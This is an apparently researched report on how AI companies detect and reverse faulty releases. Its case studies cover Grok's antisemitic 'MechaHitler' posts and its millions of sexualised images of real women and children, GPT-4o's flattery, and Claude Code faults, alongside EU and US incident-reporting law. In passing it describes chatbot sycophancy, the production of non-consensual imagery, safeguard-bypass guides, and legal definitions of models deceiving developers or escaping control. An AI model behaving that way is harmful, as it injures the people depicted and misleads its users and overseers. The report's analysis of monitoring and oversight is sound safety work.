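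Anthropic still responds much faster to faults that computers can count. On 27 November 2026, requests to Fable 5.2 began returning more errors than usual, and the company released a fix six minutes after its first public notice, according to Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

That same week, developers were accusing Claude of sabotaging their machine-learning projects, and one post about it reached 1.2 million views. *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026) describes how the researcher Xinya Du tested the accusation in 855 Claude Code sessions. Du kept the model and the tasks the same but varied what Claude was told about the purpose of its code, such as whether it would help to train a new model. Software then checked whether the code worked. This is far stronger evidence than a collection of screenshots, but it doesn't show whether an update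 had made Claude worse, because Du didn't compare releases. That would require running the same tasks on the versions before and after the update, which Anthropic is in the best position to do.

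## Grok on X: antisemitic posts in July 2025 and sexualised images in January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X (formerly Twitter). It has its own account on X and replies publicly when someone mentions that account in a post. Its faults were therefore public, whereas Anthropic's customers could each see only their own sessions and struggled to show that Claude had got worse. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler. Around the new year of 2026 it posted millions of sexualised images, including altered photos of real women and children. Both times, the change that caused the problem reached X's users all at once.

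### Sixteen hours in July 2025

At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated software that supplies instructions to Grok's account. The update brought back instructions that the company had stopped using. The next day the chatbot posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled the chatbot 16 hours after the update, at about 3 pm. If staff noticed at 8 am, the detection time was nine hours and the reversal time seven. The company worked out only later that the overnight update was to blame, so engineers may not have known at first which change to reverse. But they didn't need to know that to stop the replies. If they had paused the account at 8 am and looked for the cause afterwards, the episode would have been almost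 half as long.

xAI used ablation to find the cause, as Anthropic later did with Claude Code's prompt, and identified three instructions in Grok's prompt: to "tell it like it is" and not be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct"; to reflect the tone of the post it was answering; and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these made Grok put being engaging ahead of its usual values and reinforce any hate speech already in a thread. Microsoft had similarly attributed Bing Chat's hostility to a tendency to match the user's tone.

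xAI's explanation may be incomplete. Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting, which an instruction to match the user's tone doesn't easily explain. Musk's explanation, that the chatbot was "too compliant to user prompts", has the same weakness. xAI also described the three lines as old. Either Grok had once run on them without praising Hitler, in which case something else must have changed since, or it had behaved this way before, and the company should have known that the lines were dangerous. xAI blamed only the change of 7 July, but a few days earlier Musk had promoted another update that was supposed to improve Grok's answers significantly. Outsiders couldn't easily check whether that update had contributed.

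xAI apologised, removed the old code, restructured the system around it and began publishing Grok's new system prompt on the code-sharing site GitHub. Publication lets outsiders spot a reckless instruction, but only if the published text includes everything the chatbot receives, and the July instructions had come in through a separate piece of code. None of these remedies would have limited the next faulty change to fewer people.

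A small release would probably have revealed this fault quickly. Suppose 1 in 1,000 replies under the restored instructions was antisemitic. By the rule of three, a test of 3,000 replies would have had about a 95% chance of producing at least one. The old version should have produced almost none, so a few cases could have set off an automatic trigger. Such a trigger could work here because software can look for praise of Hitler. It might have missed GPT-4o's flattery, since OpenAI's measurements improved as the model became more flattering.

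Shadow deployment on copies of real posts would have been even better, and it suits Grok's account because people on X often ask it just one question. It would also have protected readers, unlike a canary, because everyone can see Grok's replies to users in a 1% test.

### The photo-editing feature

On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photos. It could remove people's clothes, put them in bikinis or change their poses, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Two days later, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) reports that users then flooded Grok's account with requests to undress women and children, and that the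 account posted the results publicly.

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by 3 January Grok's account was posting about "lapses in safeguards" that needed urgent repair. The chatbot writes many of the account's posts, so this is weak evidence of what the company knew. But City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X's Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues* reports that Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to answer. X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January according to the Times, or 9 January according to The Independent; time zones may explain the difference. On 14 January X announced that nobody could use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing.

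### Counting the images

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had posted publicly from 29 December to 8 January, and used an AI tool to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. The Center counted 12,995 images as sexualised, and 101 of those appeared to show children. It then scaled up:

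4.62 million × 12,995 / 20,000 ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images

4.62 million × 101 / 20,000 ≈ 23,300 sexualised images that appear to show children

Over 11 days, 3.0 million images come to about 190 a minute.

With a sample this large, chance could have changed the total by only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is based on only 101 images, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes by the AI tool could have changed the total more. If the tool had missed nothing but had wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless images, the true share would be 61% instead of 65%, and the total about 2.8 million.

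The definition was also broad. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, it included any photorealistic image of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. The Center didn't examine users' requests or the original photos, so it couldn't tell how many images showed real people, how many photos had been sexual to begin with, or who had consented. The 3 million estimate is a good measure of how much sexualised material Grok posted, but it isn't a count of victims, because it would include images of people Grok had invented and of women who had asked for pictures of themselves in swimsuits.

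In a separate count for The New York Times, Conger and colleagues used two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to judge whether an image was sexual. People checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images posted between 31 December and 8 January, or about 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center's total is higher partly because it includes men and children and covers two more days. Its estimate for women alone was almost 2 million, so the two counts roughly agree. The agreement matters because Musk had sued the Center in 2023 over its earlier research on X, and readers might suspect it of exaggerating. A court dismissed the suit, and Conger and colleagues reported in January 2026 that an appeal was pending.

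Both counts omit images that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

### How much a small release would have helped

At 190 sexualised images a minute, Grok would produce 273,600 a day (190 × 60 × 24) with the feature open to everyone. If only 1% of users had the feature and used it at the same rate, Grok would produce about 2,700 a day, or about 30,000 over the 11 days instead of 3 million.

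Even the one-day trial would have produced about 21 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which few people would accept in a test. The people depicted also wouldn't have been limited to the 1%, since anyone's photo on X could have been used, including photos of people who had never heard of the feature.

The calculation assumes that use rises in proportion to the number of people who have the feature, which probably wasn't the case. Grok posted 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with them, about 14 times as many. The new feature can't explain the whole increase, because it was already available on 29 and 30 December. Even if Grok had posted all 311,762 images on those two days, the rate would have been about 156,000 a day, less than a third of the 490,000 a day that followed. News coverage and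 the holiday may have contributed, but the timing strongly suggests that people were copying what they saw.

An example with made-up numbers shows what imitation does to a trial. Suppose everyone has the feature, 1,000 people think of undressing somebody without seeing it done, and each image inspires 0.9 more on average. The total is:

1,000 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − 0.9) = 10,000

Now suppose a random 1% of users have the feature. Only about 10 of the original 1,000 people can use it. Each image inspires 0.009 more instead of 0.9, because 99 out of 100 people who want to copy it can't. The total is about 10 images. An engineer who multiplied that by 100 would expect about 1,000 images from a full release, which would actually produce 10,000.

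A random trial would therefore have prevented more harm than its size suggests while making the feature look safer than it was. The opposite could also have happened if the few people with access had taken requests from everyone else. Releasing the feature in one country would have given a better forecast, because users there could copy one another. In the example, if a country had 1% of users and they mostly followed each other, it would produce close to 100 images, and scaling that up would give the right total. But people in that country would have suffered the abuse, and the trial still wouldn't have included a post by X's owner to the whole platform.

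xAI would have learned more by testing for obvious misuse before release. Staff could have asked Grok to undress consenting colleagues in photos. If Grok had complied with even half of such requests, the chance of ten refusals in a row would have been less than 1 in 1,000. Staff would not have needed to test pictures of children, because a tool that undresses adults on request is plainly unsafe to release for use on anyone's photos.

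The misuse was foreseeable. TechSpot reports that xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual material in August 2025. Fake sexual imagery already had a large audience. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the biggest forums for it, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues, and has since closed. xAI may have had too few people working on the problem. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites press reports that, according to internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

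As with GPT-4o, the release would have passed if X had judged it by its usual measures of success, such as how much people used the product. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced, without mentioning the images, that a surge of traffic over four days had brought the highest engagement in the company's history.

X publicly held users responsible. A spokesperson said anyone who got Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, which could mean a permanent suspension and a report to the police. Punishment may deter some people, but it comes after the image is public. It also doesn't apply to images that are humiliating but legal, as many of the bikini pictures may have been.

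### A restriction that left the feature on sale

In January 2026, X limited who could use Grok's account to make images, and later what they could ask for, but it did not roll the feature back.

| Date | What X restricted | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January 2026 | Only paying users could have Grok's account make images | Pay and undress people as before, or use Grok's website free |
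| 14 January 2026 | Nobody could have the account make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis | Ask for leotards and one-piece swimsuits, or use Grok's app and website |

Conger and colleagues report that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images. It may also have made abusers easier to trace, since they had to give payment details. But paying users could still undress strangers in images, and Futurism reported that Grok's website went on making graphic images for free. Engadget called the restricted image tool "a premium feature". Microsoft's cap on Bing Chat also left the product running, but it ended conversations before the point where problems usually began. X's paywall did not address the conditions that caused the harm, and it gave the company a reason to keep the feature.

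A rollback would have removed the editing feature from everyone, both in the app and on the website, until xAI had safeguards that worked. If X had done this on 5 January, when Ofcom made contact, it would have prevented roughly 800,000 sexualised images over the next three days, at the average rate. Users would also have lost about 440,000 other images, some of which they presumably wanted for good reasons. That is a small loss, and X could have restored the feature later.

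Removing the feature wouldn't have taken down images already posted. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X. Even where X had taken down a post, anyone with the direct web address could still open the image.

The later restrictions didn't end the problem either. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and that guides to getting around the safeguards were circulating openly. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Grok had made sexualised images of people in tests even when users stated that the subjects hadn't consented. The article doesn't make clear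 who ran the tests or when, so they may predate some of X's fixes.

### The official investigations

Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's new restrictions but kept the case open. It is examining whether X broke the Online Safety Act, a UK law that requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and protect users from it.

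On 3 February Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that current law restricts what Ofcom can do about standalone chatbots. Ofcom could therefore act most easily against the part of Grok that X had already restricted, and had less power over the app and website, where people could still make the images in private. Ofcom also announced that its researchers would test X and Grok in February and March, using accounts it controlled.

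In October Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content, after X closed gaps, not directly related to Grok, that had let unverified accounts see pornography. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator hadn't yet decided whether there were reasonable grounds to believe X had broken the law. If it finds such grounds, it must first issue a provisional notice and let X respond. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases ask a court to have a site blocked. In early December 2026 the case was still open, with an update due by the end of the year.

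Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told Parliament's Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee in October that the regulator hadn't known what Grok did with nudification until it investigated. "It just appeared", he said (*Oral evidence*, 2026). A regulator that learns of a feature at the same time as the public can do little to limit its use in the first few days.

The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The case examines whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). ICTbusiness' *EC Launches Probe Into X Over Grok Issues* reports that this includes whether X prepared a special risk assessment before releasing Grok features that could greatly change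 those risks. The Commission had not announced a decision by early December.

Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X has published under the same law mentioned or assessed Grok as a possible risk. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". This finding comes from her own forthcoming study, not from the Commission. She concluded that X couldn't legitimately treat Grok as a separate service, because Grok is either part of X or closely tied to it. Her reading makes sense for the version that posts from an account on X and answers X's users. If the Commission disagreed, a company could keep a risky product out of its reports by calling it a different service.

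The court cases are still at the accusation stage. In the United States, plaintiffs accuse xAI of training Grok on child sexual abuse material and omitting industry-standard safeguards. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the deepfake controversy to raise X's value, according to press reports that Vergnolle cites. Clubic reports that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock-market listing documents. The company produced this figure for investors, and a court could award much more or nothing.

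### The EU ban on nudification tools

The EU has also amended its AI Act, which since 2 December 2026 has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of people without their consent. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, with bringing the ban into the package of amendments. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

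McNamara describes the ban as applying to systems "designed to" make such images. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers also may not put any AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material, for example software that detects abuse. The ban would therefore cover a general chatbot or image editor that lacked those safeguards, including Grok, as well as specialised "nudifier" apps. The rule requires companies to deal with this misuse before release, when xAI could have done so most easily.

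The ban covers less than the Center's count did. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it applies to realistic pictures and recordings that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. An ordinary bikini picture of an adult, even an unwelcome one, would probably fall outside that definition. Many of the 3 million images might therefore have been lawful under the ban, but nobody can say how many without the information on identity and consent that the Center lacked.

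Enforcing the EU's ban on nudification apps is the harder problem. The day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to stop such apps from spreading on their platforms. In January, Apple and Google kept Grok in their app stores despite rules against such apps and an open letter from 28 advocacy groups.

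Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found eight, all women, in sexualised fake images that were still online. Before the ban took effect, they criticised EU rules for acting only after the harm and for relying on victims to find and report the images. The ban addresses the first criticism when companies comply. They also noted that the strictest duties applied only to the largest platforms, while most of the harm was on small sites, often outside the EU. X has offices that regulators can contact and revenue to pay fines. For the small sites, Shultz and colleagues want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to share responsibility for cutting off the tools.

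## Rules that require staged access, withdrawal or incident reports

Regulators could pursue X over illegal content, but GPT-4o's flattery and Claude's bad code were legal. Limits on faults like those would have to come from rules about how companies release and monitor AI. The EU, three American states and Australia have written such rules, but none requires an AI company to test a change on a small group of users first.

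### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that supply general-purpose models, with stricter duties for those whose models pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained powers to enforce them, including by recalling models, a year later.

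The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is one way companies can choose to comply with the EU AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter lists "staging the access to the model" among its examples of safety measures, for instance by "gradually expanding access based on post-market monitoring". Companies that sign the Code can use other measures instead, such as filters.

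The Code is stricter about reversing a release. Companies commit to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "as necessary" if they find its systemic risks unacceptable. They don't have to keep an earlier version ready, so a company could roll back slowly and still comply.

The Code also requires a company to reassess the risks before releasing an update if it has deliberately changed the model enough to undermine the model's earlier safety case. One example is further training that materially alters the model's "propensities", meaning how it tends to behave. The April 2025 update changed how GPT-4o behaved, but this duty would have helped little because OpenAI had no test for flattery.

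After release, companies that sign the Code commit to monitoring their models and to checking media reports and social media posts for serious incidents. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm, and runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
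| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's mental or physical health | 15 days |

A final report, with an analysis of the cause, is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. These reports can help regulators learn from a fault, but they come too late to limit most releases. If OpenAI had learned of a user's breakdown on 27 April 2025, the day it recognised the problem with GPT-4o, its first report would have been due on 12 May, almost two weeks after the rollback ended.

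The AI Act has stronger duties for *high-risk* systems, such as software that sorts job applications. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because people confide in it. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them, report serious incidents, and correct, withdraw, disable or recall any that break the rules. But the EU has postponed the high-risk obligations until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

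### Three American states

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although SB 315's audits start a year later. All three laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

California gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state, according to AGORA's archive copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025). New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. New York counts from when the company determines that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Illinois counts from when the company knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that one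 has occurred, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The Illinois rule is better because a company can't gain time by delaying its conclusion. In all three states, the limit is 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

None of these laws requires a staged release or a rollback. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to build shutdown mechanisms, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 dropped that requirement, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

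Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks and respond to critical incidents, and comply with it. A company that put a rollback trigger in its framework would have to act on it. From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit of compliance. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives auditors access to unredacted documents and requires the company to publish a summary of the findings. An auditor could then compare a promised trigger with what the company did. However, a company is less likely to fail an audit if it promises nothing specific.

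The public will learn less from the incident reports than it did from Tesla's recall filing, because California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals once a year.

### Australia's advice to its own agencies

Australia's technical standard for AI in government comes closest to ordinary cloud practice. The Digital Transformation Agency advises that agencies "should" have a rollout and rollback strategy, move traffic between old and new versions, and test a new version before sending it traffic. After a "pre-defined critical failure", software should restore the last stable version automatically. For any other failure, a person should decide what to do.

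The standard doesn't suggest a size for the first group, and it doesn't bind OpenAI. An agency that had built a service on GPT-4o could have rolled back to the older version in April 2025 only if OpenAI still offered it. The agency would also have needed to define flattery as a critical failure beforehand, which few people would have thought to do.

| Rule | In force in December 2026? | Requires a limited first release? | Requires the ability to reverse? | Would it have covered the GPT-4o update? |
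|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for companies that sign | No, staging is an optional example | Partly, through withdrawal or recall | Possibly, if OpenAI had recognised the change or a serious injury |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | No | No | Partly, through withdrawal, disabling or recall | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No, from January 2027 | No | No | No |
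| Illinois SB 315 | No, from January 2027 | No | No | No |
| Australian standard | Yes, as advice to agencies | Advises shifting traffic, with no set size | Advises it | Only in an agency's own service |

The last column is hypothetical, because OpenAI released the update before any of the EU or state duties applied.

### Harm too spread out to be an incident

The state laws would have missed GPT-4o because of how they define an incident. California's definition covers four events:

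- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in "a single incident". It must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. New York and Illinois use much the same definitions.

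The nearly 50 mental health crises that The New York Times found among ChatGPT users happened in separate conversations over many months. Even ten times as many would probably not have counted, because encouraging a delusion isn't on the list of things the model must have done. The deception clause wouldn't cover GPT-4o's flattery of its users either, because it concerns models that deceive their developers.

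MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes all three laws as narrowly focused on the most severe harms. One argument for this narrow focus is that an emergency office receiving every complaint about a chatbot could easily overlook a report about a biological weapon.

The EU Code is broader. It covers serious harm to one person's mental health, even if the model contributed only indirectly, and requires companies to consider risks to "public mental health". Companies must also assess "harmful manipulation", which the Code defines as "strategic distortion" of people's behaviour or beliefs. If a model flatters people because they reward it for flattery, that may not be strategic, so it could fall outside the definition.

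Even a broad definition works case by case, so it can miss harm that only statistics can reveal. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 500 million weekly users, 750,000 people would show signs of suicidal planning or intent on the old version and 900,000 on the new one. Nobody could identify the extra 150,000. For any one of the 900,000, the chance that the update made the difference would be about one in six (150,000 ÷ 900,000). If the company asked in each case whether the update was more likely than not to blame, the answer would always be no. The Code sets a lower bar, a suspicion "with reasonable likelihood", but without a control group the company might not suspect the update at all.

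A rule could instead require a report when a guardrail metric worsens by a set amount compared with the control group. But if companies chose the metrics, the rule would give them a reason not to measure harms. In early 2025 OpenAI wasn't searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it would have had nothing to report. Regulators would need to specify at least a few metrics, and suicidal intent is an obvious candidate.

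### A plan for withdrawing a model

Two years before SB 53, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed in *Deployment corrections*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that developers prepare a range of ways to restrict a model after release. They were concerned with catastrophic risks, but companies have used many of the same methods on smaller problems.

| Response | Examples from the proposal | A comparable case |
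|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block abusers, or admit only approved customers | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Limit how often people use it | Cap the number of prompts | Bing Chat's daily limit |
| Restrict capabilities or features | Filter answers, reset long conversations | Bing Chat's five-turn limit |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, limit access to tools | Claude in Chrome's blocked websites |
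| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut its power or destroy it | Microsoft's Twitter chatbot in 2016 |

To prepare, a developer first works out what could go wrong and what evidence should prompt a response. In one example, the developer learns that somebody has used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. It calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model running for approved customers whose safety depends on it, and moves everyone else to the previous generation. To do this quickly, the company needs a written plan, trained staff and substitutes already agreed with those customers. O'Brien and colleagues cite Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, as saying that preparation greatly reduced the red tape in fixing Bing Chat.

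The plan also has to specify who can act. The proposal favours automatic responses where a person would be too slow, and human judgement for dangers that nobody foresaw. It cites Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the line can pull to stop production. At OpenAI, the Model Behavior team had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o but evidently had no similar way to stop it.

Another of the proposal's scenarios shows how hard it is to set a trigger. A fault makes a model give irrelevant answers to 15% of requests, rising to 30% over the next hour. People see only about a tenth of these answers, because other software sends most of the requests. An automatic limit shuts off most access when users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. If that means 3% of all answers, complaints in the first hour would be at most 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5%, and the limit could not take effect until the fault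 affected 30% of requests.

Companies may hesitate to withdraw a model even when they have a good plan for doing so. A withdrawal can break customers' products, send them to competitors and breach contracts that guarantee a minimum level of service. A cautious company also suffers these harms alone if its rivals keep selling models with the same danger. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before other businesses had come to depend on either. They expect withdrawals to get harder as dependence grows. The pressure on OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o in August 2025 fits this, although it came largely from individual subscribers rather than businesses.

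The proposal's remedies include contracts that permit withdrawal, refunds or credits for customers, and a shared fund like those that shipowners use to cover large losses. The most useful remedy is probably to have a substitute ready, because this reduces both the harm to customers and the company's costs. But the substitute may have the same fault, as OpenAI found when it went back to a version of GPT-4o that also flattered people. The proposal allows for this by suggesting that a company may have to withdraw earlier versions too.

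None of this works for models that people can download, since the developer can't take back the copies. O'Brien and colleagues were also unsure whether their methods would help against diffuse social harms, which may never appear as a clear incident.

### What developers have promised

A company's published safety framework is the natural place to state what would trigger a rollback. *Deployment corrections* recommends setting thresholds in advance, and *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) agrees, adding that thresholds need to be supported by continuous monitoring. But a framework can satisfy the state laws by describing how the company would respond to a critical incident, without giving a numerical threshold at which it would roll back a release.

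The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a kind of rollback criterion. If a released model turned out to need stronger safeguards than it had, and Anthropic couldn't adequately reduce the risk in the meantime, the company would withdraw it and substitute a less capable one. The criterion concerned dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons, and would not have applied to a model that flattered people or wrote worse code.

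OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises in their post-mortems address those faults more directly, but neither company named a level of harm at which it would reverse a release. The state laws also don't require a company to keep a promise made in a blog post unless it includes that promise in its framework.

### Would fixed rules slow repairs?

A law that required every change to start with a small share of users would also delay repairs. If OpenAI had been required to limit its emergency change to GPT-4o's system prompt to 5% of users for the first two days, about 475 million of its 500 million weekly users would have waited that long for even a partial fix. The EU Code could cause a similar delay when a repair changes a model substantially, because the company must finish reassessing the model before releasing the repair. The company can reuse the parts of its earlier assessment that are still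 valid, and the Commission's AI Office can accept the full written report up to 15 business days late.

Lawmakers could avoid most of this by treating restrictions and rollbacks differently from new versions. Switching off a feature or restoring a version that the company has already assessed adds little risk, so the company could do it immediately and report it afterwards. Vehicle recall law already allowed Tesla to begin delivering the correction to owners four days before it filed its report.

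A new patch is riskier than a return to the old version. Cloudflare caused its outage of 5 December 2025 while rushing to protect customers from a security flaw. But some patches are too urgent for a two-day trial, especially if the old version is also dangerous. An emergency exception could cover them if the company had to explain afterwards why it used it.

Fixed thresholds are also hard to set, because one that is too sensitive will trigger the withdrawal of good products and one that isn't sensitive enough will miss bad ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest low thresholds for mild steps, such as filtering answers, and high ones for a shutdown. A law could also let the company set its own thresholds but require it to record them before each release, so that an auditor could check whether it acted when one was reached. The company could still choose the wrong measure, as OpenAI might well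 have done in April 2025 by choosing a fall in user approval.

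## What the cases share, and the cost of learning from public complaint

The new laws mostly leave companies to decide which faults to look for. In most of the cases so far, people noticed the fault before any software detected it. The table below lists the cases roughly in order of detection time and adds a new one, an image feature that Meta withdrew in July 2026. Some of the times are estimates based on published dates.

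| Case | First exposure | What revealed the fault | Detection time | Reversal time | Known scale | Automatic trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | Whole network | Automatic alarm | 3 minutes | 22 minutes | Sites with 28% of its web traffic | For software, not settings |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Whole network | Automatic alarm | 3 minutes | 3 hours | Most core traffic | For software, not settings |
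| Grok's antisemitic posts, 2025 | Everyone on X | Public posts that staff saw | About 9 hours | About 7 hours | Not published | None reported |
| Tesla, 2021 | Beta testers | Drivers' reports | Less than a day | Hours to a day for most cars | About 11,700 cars | None reported |
| Meta's Instagram images, 2026 | Meta AI users in the launch countries | Public criticism | 3 days at most | About 3 days, including detection | Not published | None reported |
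| GPT-4o, 2025 | Small A/B test, then everyone in about a day | Complaints and internal signals | About 3 days | 1–2 days | 500 million weekly users | None that measured flattery |
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Waiting-list preview | Conversations that testers published | About a week | A few days, by a cap | Testers in more than 169 countries | None reported |
| Grok's sexualised images, 2026 | Everyone on X | Public posts, the press, Ofcom | A week at most | 9 days, and only in part | About 3 million images | None reported |
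| Claude's routing error, 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests | Users' reports | About 3 weeks | 1–3 weeks | 30% of Claude Code users | Canaries, which missed it |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Limited release, then the fleet | Monitoring, a video, citations | 6–10 weeks | At least 18 days | 3,067 cars | None reported |
| Claude Code's three faults, 2026 | Claude Code users | Users' reports, then broader tests | Not published | 4–34 days, including detection | Not published | None that caught them |

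### Three patterns

Cloudflare's alarms went off within three minutes because its servers were already counting errors. Every other company in the table took at least several hours to recognise its fault, although software could have counted some of the faults, such as Claude's stray Thai characters and Grok's praise of Hitler.

The signal mattered less when companies had to reverse a release. Cloudflare needed three hours to do so in November because its engineers couldn't find the cause. X knew what was wrong with Grok's image editing and still left part of it on sale, so the company's willingness to give up a popular feature mattered more than its engineering.

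When the fault was in how a chatbot behaved, approval and engagement metrics did not reveal it. Microsoft reported 71% approval for Bing Chat's answers in the week it was insulting people, OpenAI's test users liked the flattering GPT-4o, and X had record engagement while Grok was generating images that undressed strangers. A guardrail metric can catch such faults only if it can worsen while users are satisfied.

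Several of the faults came from changes that seemed too minor to need careful staging. Cloudflare sent out settings in seconds, Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, and xAI brought back old instructions through a separate piece of code. OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the update to be "fairly subtle", but later concluded that no launch is "small".

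In each case, staff judged the risk by the size of the change, but the damage depended more on how many people it could reach. It would be safer to give every change that reaches all users at least a short canary, even a one-line change. A short canary wouldn't have caught the flattery, but half an hour on a few servers would probably have prevented both Cloudflare outages.

### Why the record is mostly failures

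The table makes staged releases look less effective than they are. When a canary stops a bad release, customers have nothing to complain about and the company has little reason to write about it. Anthropic said in its 2025 post-mortem that it doesn't typically share so much technical detail, but that the scope and complexity of the faults justified it. Tesla published dates because the law required a recall report.

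The cases can show what kinds of fault get past a staged release, but not how often, because companies rarely report the faults they catch. If a company's canaries stop 95 of 100 faulty releases and it publishes accounts of four of the other five, a reader will see four canaries that failed and none that worked. Microsoft's figure of 155 failures caught in Azure and Google's estimate of hundreds of prevented outages are rare exceptions, and no chatbot company has published anything comparable.

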